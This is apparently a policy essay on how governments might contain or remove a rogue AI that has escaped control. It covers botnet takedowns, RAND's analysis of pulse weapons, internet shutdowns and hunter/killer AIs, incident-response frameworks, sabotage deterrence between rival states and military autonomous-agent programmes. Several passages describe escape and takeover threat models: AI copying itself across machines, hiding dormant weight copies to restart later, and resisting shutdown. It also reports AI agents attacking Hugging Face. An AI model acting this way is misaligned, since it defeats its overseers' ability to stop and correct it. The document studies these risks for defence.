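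An AI agent is harder to predict than botnet malware. Even if its model's weights stay the same, the agent can write new software, move to another machine or stop using a communication channel that starts behaving oddly. It may have no built-in stop command, and it would have little reason to obey one from a stranger. Roberto Baldoni, the first head of Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency, argues in an article for CEPA, a think tank, that agents which adapt after failure can copy themselves across borders faster than a government can organise its defences.

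Botnet operators adapt too. Gootloader, one of the programs in November's Endgame operation, was out of reach for a long time because its operators kept developing it, according to the Dutch police statement *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (Politie, 2026). Raptor Train's operators tried to prevent the FBI's operation and failed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. So police can beat an opponent who responds, but an AI would differ in speed. Volt Typhoon took about two days to start recovering its routers, while an AI agent might react in minutes.

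Defenders would have an advantage against a rogue AI system because fewer machines can run one than can run ordinary botnet malware. The old routers in the KV botnet could pass on traffic, but they could not have run a large language model. If one in a thousand of QakBot's 700,000 machines had a suitable processor, an AI system that infected the same machines could run on only 700 of them. Police could phone the owners of those 700, and many would be companies whose technical staff could disconnect a server within the hour.

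This advantage will shrink as smaller models improve. The system could also use hacked machines as relays, much as Volt Typhoon did, so that its traffic seemed to come from thousands of homes while the model ran in one data centre. Disabling the relays would cut the model off from its victims for a while, but somebody would still have to find the data centre.

Another advantage is that developers can close commercial accounts, as Anthropic did in the two Claude cases, though the criminals can then try to open new ones. TrickBot's operators could similarly try to buy new servers, so Microsoft blocked those attempts too. A developer that closes an account should also look for the customer's other accounts and watch for new ones. Baldoni wants governments to agree in advance when companies may take such steps on systems those companies control, and to reserve for governments any decision to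 enter infrastructure in another country.

### What if the police miss some of the machines?

Cutting the number of infected machines by 90 percent was an excellent result against Coreflood because the remaining machines could no longer get orders from the criminals. TrickBot lost 94 percent of its known servers but recovered because its operators still had a few working controllers and could add more. The number of machines the police miss therefore matters less than whether those machines can rebuild the network.

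To shut down an AI system that can copy itself, the police would have to find every copy, which no botnet operation has had to do. In most takedowns, investigators find infected machines by recording which ones contact the controlling server, and this method would miss an inactive copy of the weights stored on a disk.

Intel 471 warned that the experienced criminals behind TrickBot would build a new network even after a perfect clean-up. An escaped AI system has no such gang behind it. If the police removed every copy and the developer secured the original, nobody would be left to start again.

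### Which rogue deployments could a takedown stop?

The record of botnet takedowns applies best to criminal AI systems that depend on a few servers, domains or accounts. Police already have the legal powers, foreign partners and technical experience to disrupt these, and would not need persistent access to anyone's computers. The operators would often return within months unless they were arrested, but so do the operators of ordinary botnets, and governments still think those worth disrupting.

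Takedowns add much less against an escaped system whose host is a cooperative company.

An escaped AI system running on hacked servers with no central control would be harder to shut down. Police could still map the network, get warrants and notify owners, as they do in botnet takedowns. But they would lack the malware's own command channel, which let them stop QakBot on hundreds of thousands of machines at once. They could ask owners or internet providers to disconnect a few dozen servers. If there were tens of thousands, police would need another way into each machine, which could be an argument for building new offensive tools.

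No takedown so far has tested that argument. Sality shows that defenders can isolate a network with no centre if they have years to study it and it does not change. They would probably have neither advantage against a capable AI system that had spread on its own.

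## Could anything remove an AI that has spread around the world?

Nobody has ever had to remove an AI system from computers around the world, so researchers must rely on reasoning instead of past cases. In a November 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer examines whether three often-suggested drastic measures would work: exploding nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI systems to fight the rogue one. He doesn't think any of them is reliable, and says in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that "we have only bad options left to us."

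The paper covers only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. That leaves out cutting the power to a data centre, isolating part of a network, bombing power stations (which would be hard to do worldwide), and trying to deter or persuade the AI. Vermeer assumes that the AI can survive without human maintainers and that the authorities already know how dangerous it is. He considers human extinction unlikely, according to Vox, but thinks governments should prepare for a loss of control.

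If all three options are bad, a government acting alone and in a hurry has no good choice, but that doesn't mean nothing would work.

### Would an electromagnetic pulse work?

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. An American test in 1962 knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii. Participants in RAND exercises run by Smith and colleagues wanted a way to counterattack the rogue AI, and pulse weapons were the most severe option they suggested.

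At full strength the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. That could permanently damage small components. But a single explosion covers only about 100,000 square kilometres at more than three-quarters of full strength, and a bigger bomb wouldn't help much because the strength levels off. Vermeer uses this figure to estimate how many explosions it would take to cover a tenth of the Earth's land:

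- The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, and a tenth of that is 15 million.
- 15 million divided by 100,000 is 150 explosions.

Covering the mainland United States alone would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. They would also have to be staggered, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, and nobody knows how long that takes.

Even 150 explosions would expose only a tenth of the world's land to a strong electromagnetic pulse. The United States could aim at the areas with the most data centres, but a copy of the model's weights on a disk elsewhere would survive.

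It is also unclear how much damage the pulse would do where it was strong. A metal-clad building without windows reduces the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar protection. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that some data centres are shielded against such pulses. The only way to find out what would happen in practice is to set off a bomb. The pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid. The AI needs the grid, but so do hospitals and water systems. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, it might recover faster than people did.

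The worst problem is that other nuclear powers might retaliate before anyone could explain the attack, which Vermeer warns "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" to them. Warning them first would help only if they believed the warning and agreed to let the United States destroy their infrastructure. If the United States could persuade them to accept that, it could probably persuade them to switch off their own data centres instead.

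Vermeer would also rather cut the power to specific targets, if anyone can identify them. But the United States isn't ready to do that either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity quickly enough. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even losing grid power might not stop a system, since backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they were disconnected from the grid. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

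### Could a government shut down the internet?

The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and to stop its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to shut down the internet, which a government could combine.

One option is to disrupt routing. The internet consists of many separate networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If the backbone companies, which run the biggest networks and connect the rest, all withdrew this information at once, almost the entire internet would become unreachable. However, the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably foreign. Monitoring systems would probably detect the disruption and start to reverse it automatically. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller networks.

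Another option is to disable the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so this may be the easier approach. But many other computers keep copies of its records, so it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI could also save the numerical addresses it needed, in which case the shutdown would mostly affect people.

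The remaining option is to disconnect the internet's physical infrastructure. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, over connections within each country, and through big companies' private links. A full disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every government.

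A partial shutdown would still slow the AI down, by an amount that depends on the model's size. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open-weight models at about one terabyte. Copying that takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at ten megabits per second. A 20-gigabyte model would take four and a half hours on the slower connection. Short messages between existing copies would hardly be delayed, so a slow internet would do more to stop a large model from spreading than to stop its copies from coordinating.

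Shutting down the internet would do enormous harm, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and the armed forces all depend on it, as would the people trying to deal with the AI. In one of the RAND exercises, participants asked for a separate, trusted way to communicate because they expected the AI to have compromised the ordinary networks. They would need it even more if their own government had shut those networks down. Vermeer stresses that a shutdown only contains the AI, so people would still have to remove it without using the internet.

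### Could another AI hunt it down?

The option closest to what supporters of offensive tools want is to release another AI system. Vermeer describes two versions.

"Digital vermin" are programs that would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. The idea comes from Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's at RAND. The vermin would have to break into new machines and keep changing as the AI fought back. Ideally they would have an off switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional because the AI might find and use it. A government might therefore release a self-spreading program that it had deliberately made hard to stop. The vermin would also slow innocent owners' work on every machine they reached, without removing the AI from any of them.

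A "hunter/killer AI" would go from machine to machine looking for the rogue AI and deleting it. It would need to be good at hacking, able to beat an opponent that adapts, and under human control. Vermeer fears that no system could beat such an opponent and also stay under human control.

Suppose the rogue AI is on 10,000 computers and a person must approve each deletion. If each approval takes one minute, a single reviewer working around the clock would need almost seven days, and the AI could keep copying itself in the meantime. A hundred reviewers would need less than two hours, but each would still have only a minute to decide whether to delete software from a stranger's computer, and some of that software might be a legitimate AI system.

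Without these approvals the hunter could keep up, but the government would have released an autonomous cyberweapon that breaks into computers around the world and decides for itself what to destroy. Its operators might lose control of it, or the rogue AI might find a way to exploit it. Vermeer's term for these systems, "tool AI", means narrow AI with little or no ability to act on its own, which hardly describes a system that has to outwit an adaptive enemy on thousands of unfamiliar machines.

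He counters that the hunter might have much more computing power. A rogue AI would have to find it on hacked devices, while a government could give the hunter whole data centres. This might make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control, if more computing power makes an AI system more capable.

Having more computing power would help against a system running on hacked office computers, since the hunter could run more copies and spend longer on each problem. The advantage would be smaller against the AI in Vermeer's paper, which might have taken over important systems and could have its own data centres. Computing power also doesn't guarantee access. If the rogue AI fixed the flaws in each computer it occupied, the hunter would have to find other ways in.

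A government could use the computing power more safely by keeping the hunter in its own data centre. The hunter would study captured copies and write a simple removal program that could not change itself or choose new targets. People would test the program and then distribute it through software companies, internet providers or a court-approved operation like the QakBot takedown. This would avoid much of the dilemma, but the rogue AI could adapt to each program, and people would then have to test a new one. The approach would probably work best before there were many copies.

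Vermeer acknowledges that all of this is speculative, but he thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, broadly agrees with Vermeer's conclusions but is more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check, according to Vox.

### Should the response depend on how control was lost?

Vermeer starts with the worst case. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) includes less extreme incidents and tries to match the response to the incident. Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, was a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper.

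The framework uses the *International AI Safety Report*'s narrow definition of loss of control, so it doesn't cover a system that criminals still control. It divides incidents in which people could regain control, at great cost, into two types. In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system deliberately resists people. In an *accidental* one, people lose control without any system intending to take it, for example because many AI agents interact too fast for anyone to intervene.

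Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These are automatic cut-offs that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices crash. An adversary calls for deliberate escalation, with more senior officials approving each step and keeping it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. There are three classes of severity:

| Class | When it applies | Response to an adversary | Response to an accident |
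|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The incident does not justify significant limits on critical infrastructure | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, deploy countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | It justifies significant limits | Shut down networks and computing, coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
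| 2 | It justifies a widespread emergency shutdown | Shut down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across many countries, cutting links between their infrastructure |

A government should move to a higher class of response only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as that response would cause. The Hugging Face attack would probably have called for a Class 0 response, since OpenAI could stop the models by itself. Class 2 measures could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve them for an imminent threat to human control of the world.

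The classes help officials think about how strong a response should be, but Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries are unclear and that the framework doesn't explain how to detect an incident or tell which type it is. Officials would have to judge the type early, perhaps with little evidence. If they mistook an adversarial AI for an accident, they might reset a circuit breaker and let the AI back out.

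It is also unclear which class a hunter/killer AI belongs in. "Countermeasure AI" appears in Class 0, but a footnote puts the tools Vermeer describes in Class 1. The higher class makes more sense for anything that spreads by itself, since the most junior officials on the ladder shouldn't decide whether to release it.

### Which should come first, containing the AI or removing it?

Gruetzemacher wants to contain the AI before trying to neutralise it. The authorities would cut off what it needs to run, mainly data centres, networks and power, and restore these only after removing it.

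Vermeer suggests a different order in one example of combining his options. AI tools would attack the rogue AI first, an internet shutdown would then limit its spread, and electromagnetic pulses would be the last resort. Gruetzemacher thinks the AI tools would be more useful after containment, because they can't immediately cut off what an AI depends on.

Gruetzemacher's order would limit the damage faster, but a hunter/killer AI needs the internet to move between machines, so it couldn't spread while the internet was shut down. The authorities could reconnect one region at a time and clean each before moving on to the next. Starting computers in a special "safe mode" after an incident, as Gruetzemacher suggests, would help. But the process would be slow, and people would be without normal services in the meantime.

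The authorities might also never be sure they had removed every copy. An adversarial AI could hide inactive copies on household devices and have them restart once life returned to normal. Gruetzemacher thinks the only certain solution would be to leave some containment measures in place indefinitely or to replace the affected computers and networks. Neither is likely unless the damage is already close to existential.

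Even a cooperative developer couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett explains that ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips, and calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If an American company deleted its dangerous model, China would have no way to confirm that the company had kept no copy. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), even switching off an AI may not end the harm if other people and systems have already acted on what it produced. Any malicious software it had written, for instance, could keep running.

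### Why do both authors want governments to plan ahead?

Gruetzemacher concludes that responding to an AI running in many countries would require either international coordination or violating other countries' sovereignty, but leaves the geopolitics for later work.

All three of Vermeer's options could involve such violations, and he still doesn't expect them to work. Their likely failure is his main reason for planning. He looked at unilateral measures because a government can't start long negotiations in the middle of a crisis. If countries had already negotiated, each could shut down its own data centres and networks quickly and with much less damage. Participants in the RAND exercises, for example, wanted a private channel to Beijing before a crisis began.

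Such planning could achieve a lot now, because a fairly small number of large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. If their owners and governments agreed in advance on what to do, they could cut a rogue AI off from most of the computers that can run a large model. They would still miss copies on smaller machines. Barnett warns that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, so more governments would have to take part over time.

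Vermeer also concludes that governments should concentrate on preventing the crisis, since they may have no way to end it. He mentions safety research, AI systems that guard other AI systems, and halting development, but does not compare them. Barnett makes a more specific case for stopping dangerous models from being trained. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few, so governments can find a building full of chips much more easily than a single rack.

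Prevention could fail, though, and it might require governments to slow down AI development, which many don't want to do. Gruetzemacher therefore puts more weight on resilience, which he considers more politically realistic. Part of resilience is making sure that people can always regain control. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless a human-controlled system regularly gives permission. Power stations could have physical shutdown controls that no hacker could override. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that the AI can't get around, so that people don't have to outsmart it.

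The rest of the work is to make a shutdown survivable, with reserves of food and medicine and backup sources of power. This would save lives in a crisis and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown. An AI system planning to take control might be deterred if it expected leaders to order one.

These measures are probably easier to agree on than a pause in AI development, but they wouldn't be cheap or quick. Gruetzemacher concedes that it is unclear which organisation could manage such an ambitious project, and that many of the measures might achieve little unless countries adopted them widely. Installing physical switches would also leave open the question of who may use them, which is the legal problem Colgan and colleagues found with electricity.

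The cheapest preparations may be those that AI companies make themselves. Gruetzemacher expects that, without much stronger regulation, only developers will be able to stop an adversarial AI while the incident is still in Class 0. He wants them to set up their own emergency procedures, including automatic cut-offs and rules for reporting worrying behaviour.

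## Would the same tools work against a rival country's AI project?

A government's hacking tools might threaten other countries, unlike an AI company's emergency procedures, because most of what disables a rogue AI system would also disable a foreign laboratory that its owners fully control. Some parts of the tools would work even better against the laboratory.

### How much of the tool carries over?

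One target might be a criminal gang running an open-weight model on a few dozen chips that it rents abroad under a false name. Another might be a state-backed laboratory training a new model on tens of thousands of chips at one site.

| Part of the tool | The gang's model | The laboratory's cluster | How much carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | Hard, because the gang hides and can move within hours | Easy, because the site is large and fixed | Little |
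| Way in | Flaws in ordinary cloud software, or a stolen login | Flaws in similar software, behind better security | Some |
| Persistent access | Not much use, because nobody knows which machines the gang will rent | Very useful, because the site stays put for years | Nearly all, if the foothold is in a data centre the laboratory also uses |
| Payload | Stops the model or deletes its weights | Does the same, or quietly spoils the training | Most |
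| Infrastructure | Servers, test equipment and staff who know AI systems | The same, with closer copies of the target's equipment | Most |
| Authority | A warrant, or permission from the host's government | A secret military or intelligence order | Almost none |

Investigators trace a gang through cloud companies and payment records, but finding a rival country's laboratory takes mostly different methods. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect satellite images to reveal even undeclared data centres. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions, so a government would also need spies.

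The gang's system and a rival country's AI laboratory run similar software on similar chips, so the same payload and infrastructure would work against both. A team that had practised on systems like the gang's would also have less to learn before it could attack a laboratory.

It is also easier to succeed against the laboratory, because delaying it may be enough. If an intruder destroys a training run on day 60 of 90, along with its saved copies, the laboratory can start again but has lost two months. An intruder who removes the gang's model has failed if the gang still has one copy of the weights.

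The only clear difference between using these tools against a rogue AI system and against a rival country's AI project is the legal authority to do so. However, a government sets most of the rules on that authority for itself, and a rival that discovers a foothold in its data centre can't see the legal memo that authorised it.

### Why would a rival fear tools meant for rogue AI?

An offensive cyber campaign takes too long if it starts only after an alarm, so a government that wants to act in time has a reason to gain access early to the computers where a rogue system might later run. A large model needs a data centre full of advanced chips, and rival laboratories use those same data centres.

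A government that breaks into another country's systems after an alarm can at least point to the rogue AI it was trying to stop. If it breaks in ahead of time to prepare for an emergency, and the other country discovers the access a year before any alarm, the government has no rogue AI to point to and its access looks the same as preparation for sabotage.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma. One state takes steps to protect itself, another feels threatened and responds, and both end up less safe. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

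In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan argues that states often can't tell defensive intrusions into their computer networks from offensive ones. States break into one another's systems partly for defensive reasons, such as learning about attacks in advance. The US National Security Agency, for example, broke into machines that Chinese hackers were using, to find out what the hackers were doing to American networks. But an intruder who came to watch can later use the same access to destroy something, and the network's owner has to plan for that.

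The United States reacts this way itself. In February 2024, American agencies judged that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group behind the KV botnet, had been positioning itself inside critical infrastructure to disrupt those systems in a crisis. China denied involvement. American officials would probably not have been reassured if China had said the footholds were there in case of a rogue AI.

Other scholars think cyber operations are less likely to cause a conflict than this suggests. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found in *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* (2015) that rival states mostly used them with restraint. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that cyber operations are poorly suited to escalation, partly because gaining access is slow and the effects are limited and hard to predict.

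The Volt Typhoon case supports the sceptics so far. The United States found the footholds, cleaned the routers and published warnings, and did not go to war. But leaders may care more about an AI laboratory than about a water company's office network. If they believe the first country to build a very powerful AI will dominate the others, they may see a foothold in their best laboratory as a threat to the country's survival.

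Lennart Maschmeyer makes a different objection in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). When hackers improve the speed of an operation, the strength of its effect or their control over it, they tend to make the other two worse. That is a problem in an emergency, when they would need all three. A saboteur with two years to prepare can give up speed, which is another reason the tools suit rival laboratories better than rogue systems.

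### Should states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects?

Some strategists think the ability to sabotage a rival's project is useful in itself. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this openly in a paper about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

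They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The argument has four steps:

1. A state that builds superintelligence might use it to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it.
2. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they will not wait to see which one happens.
3. Large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect.
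4. A state that tries to get far ahead must therefore expect its rivals to disable the project, and this should discourage it from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the major powers are already in this position. To keep it stable, they want states to agree on a ladder of escalation, so that nobody mistakes a small operation for the start of a war. The ladder starts with spying, followed by covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities.

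They also want states to improve their cyberattacks on AI projects to avoid having to bomb data centres. They consider preparing such attacks a well-defined technical problem and deciding when to use them a much messier one. That seems right, and it applies to rogue AI too, since a government could have an excellent payload and still not know whether to use it.

A state could instead try to protect its laboratory by building it underground, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

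Alongside sabotage, the paper recommends building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them, possibly with AI inspectors that report whether a site is breaking the rules without revealing its secrets. Inspection would help states leave ordinary AI services alone. The paper also mentions off-switches that several states would control jointly.

Unlike a rogue AI, a rival country's AI project is under its government's control and may not have harmed anyone. The attacker acts before the system is finished, and may only need to delay it. The rival government will resist, whereas a government might welcome help against a gang that rents chips in its country.

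Deterrence also requires the rival to know about the threat, but if a state reveals a foothold in the rival's networks, the rival will remove it. A state can partly get around this by showing that it is good at hacking without saying where it has got in. That may deter the rival, but it also gives the rival a reason to search all its networks and to suspect any foreign offer of help with a rogue AI.

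### What do the critics of sabotage say?

Several critics doubt that MAIM would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM would require a state to attack first, based on its own guess about what a laboratory was about to achieve.

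That guess could easily be wrong. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may miss a rival's real progress or see danger where there is none. For instance, a rival can make a breakthrough in methods without constructing a new building that satellites could photograph.

Even fairly good spies would produce many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose 10 of 200 large AI projects are dangerous, and spies judge each project correctly 90 percent of the time. They would identify 9 of the dangerous projects but also flag 19 harmless ones. If a state attacked every project its spies flagged, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

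David Abecassis, one of Barnett's co-authors on the paper about halting dangerous AI development, is more sympathetic to deterrence. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis argues that deterrence would need clearer red lines, drawn earlier. The main red line in the original paper is AI research that runs without people. A rival that noticed this might have very little time left to respond.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They think states can learn a lot about one another's projects by spying, that red lines can deter without being perfectly precise, and that the alternatives are worse. The point about spying is fairly convincing while leading projects still need huge data centres and thousands of staff, but it will be less so if a small team can get the same result with much less computing power.

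Their other point depends on which alternatives are available. Under Frelinger and Mueller's resilience strategy, for example, a country would prepare to live with a rival's AI rather than try to stop it. The country would give up the chance to prevent a disaster in the rival's laboratory, but it wouldn't have to plant anything there.

### What if a rival's laboratory loses control of its own system?

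Hendrycks and colleagues treat a state's loss of control over its AI as a threat to everyone else's security that would justify sabotage. A state trying to stop a rogue deployment would have the same target and would probably use the same footholds and payload.

The rival laboratory might be in one of three positions:

- It doesn't know that it has lost control. A warning would probably be the quickest remedy.
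- It knows and is trying to stop the system. An offer of help might be useful, and an intrusion would get in the way.
- It knows and refuses to act, or its government won't let it. Only here would breaking in add much.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for more than a week. If Chinese intelligence had noticed before OpenAI did, China could have argued that an American laboratory had lost control of a dangerous system and that somebody had to stop it. The agents were far from superintelligent, so Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably not have wanted an attack, but a government that wanted to attack the laboratory could have used the incident as an excuse.

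If Chinese hackers had then entered OpenAI's network, OpenAI would have had two sets of intruders to trace, and staff might have confused the hackers with the agents. The US government would almost certainly have called the intrusion an attack on a leading American company. An email warning OpenAI would have been cheaper and probably faster, since nearly all of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the problem.

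The third position is a real gap, but a government would first need to know that its rival was in that position. From outside, a laboratory hiding a loss of control looks much like one keeping ordinary secrets. The best evidence would come from spies or footholds inside the laboratory, which would bring back the security dilemma. Joint off-switches would avoid this, but both governments would have to agree on them before either had anything to hide.

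### How did officials choose when they didn't know who was attacking?

Smith and colleagues' RAND exercises, in which players acted as the US president's security advisers, are the best public evidence on how American officials might handle such confusion. RAND ran the two-hour "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over about two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October.

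In the first turn, a cyberattack had struck driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries were reporting similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, and their motives were unknown.

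The players' choices in the first turn depended heavily on whom they blamed, as Smith and colleagues describe:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

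A wrong guess could therefore be disastrous. If the United States sent its fleet towards Taiwan in response to an attack by a rogue AI, it would lose the partner it most needed and might start a war. The players were also more inclined to act aggressively when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, which is when they would have had the least time to check.

They looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military networks, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. None of these requires a foothold in another country. In the second turn, once they knew they were facing a rogue AI, they wished for a way to counterattack. They also suggested writing rules of engagement for this kind of opponent in advance.

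The exercises are limited evidence. Of the 50 people listed as taking part, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in one exercise. The other 33 participants were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. All the players took American roles, so the exercises don't show how Beijing would have reacted to an American counterattack, or whether it would have believed the attacker was a rogue AI.

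The second turn also removed the hardest problem, because everyone was told who was responsible. In a real crisis, officials might still be arguing about that a week later, and a government accused of launching the attack would have a strong incentive to blame a rogue AI.

### What are governments already building?

The US Army is developing a tool that could in principle be used against either a rogue AI or a rival country's AI project. In October 2026 The Intercept reported on documents it had obtained about ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme for AI agents that move through computer networks by themselves. The documents describe agents capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets" (Biddle, 2026, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*).

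A question-and-answer document for companies says the programme is "primarily focused" on offence. Neutralising a threat could mean disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the target. A government would want to do the same things to a rogue AI system.

*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software "must operate with minimal human oversight" and must work in cloud systems and on networks with no outside connection. Slides from a June meeting with companies give an example in which the software arrives on a laptop, finds other devices nearby and makes a version of itself for each.

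The programme is at an early stage. Companies sent in 65 proposals, five presented theirs in October, and the Army and its partner organisation chose one on 8 October without naming the company. The slides gave a prototype date of around 23 November, about six months after work was due to start. That date has probably slipped, because the contract was not yet in place in October. A prototype six months after the company was chosen would arrive in April 2027.

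Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarises the Intercept article, adds that the agents would hide their activity, report back as little as possible and delete themselves when finished. This design makes sense for an attack on an enemy but would be a poor one for a rogue-AI emergency, because the host would need to know what the agents had changed and other governments would want proof that the agents were gone.

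Experts told The Intercept that the agents might do something their operators didn't intend. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give autonomous systems a mandate to neutralise threats. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, worried that if an adversary had set up its controls inside an American water utility, the agents might take down the utility on the way to their target. The same concerns would apply to Vermeer's hunter/killer AI.

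Other military statements are more cautious. US Cyber Command, the military's main hacking organisation, has ruled out fully autonomous deployment, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (April 2026). In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, says people are still responsible for all the risk when agents search the military's own networks. ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements are hard to reconcile with these statements, unless "minimal" oversight means more oversight than the word suggests.

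The other reported programme uses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company restricted access to because of its hacking skills. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help the agency use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that two people familiar with the arrangement thought it would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran.

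It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the model. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the NSA first tried Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and only later began exploring offensive uses. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that neither the NSA nor Anthropic had publicly confirmed the arrangement as of early June.

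The evidence that the model finds flaws quickly is firmer. During a test with US intelligence agencies, Mythos identified weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, an unnamed official told the Associated Press (Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner had said that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, but the official cautioned that Mythos could not necessarily exploit weaknesses as quickly as it found them.

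If AI makes breaking in much faster, governments will have less need to plant footholds before an emergency, which would weaken one cause of the security dilemma. But they could then break into any rival data centre at short notice, so its owners would no longer be reassured by searching for footholds and finding none.

Neither the Army nor the NSA has publicly justified its programme by citing rogue AI. Published accounts of the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE refer to adversaries, threats and targets, and those of the NSA's work refer to foreign networks. The Intercept mentions AI agents that have escaped control as a reason to worry about ECHOTRIBBLE, not as the Army's reason for building it.

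The closest example of such a justification is for a defensive project. According to DefenseScoop, an Army official mentioned the Hugging Face attack in connection with Griffin, a project to automate the detection of hackers in the Army's own networks. Even Griffin grew out of an exercise about a human adversary. The Army asked 14 companies how to respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists.

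No government appears to have publicly justified an offensive cyber tool as a way to stop a rogue AI. Researchers and players in exercises have made this argument, while armed forces build similar tools for ordinary military reasons. If a government later adopted the argument, its rivals could reasonably point out that the tools existed before the justification.

### Do the major powers have these tools already?

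Supporters of offensive tools can reply that the United States and China have been breaking into each other's networks for decades. If both can already attack AI laboratories, preparing for rogue AI adds little to the danger.

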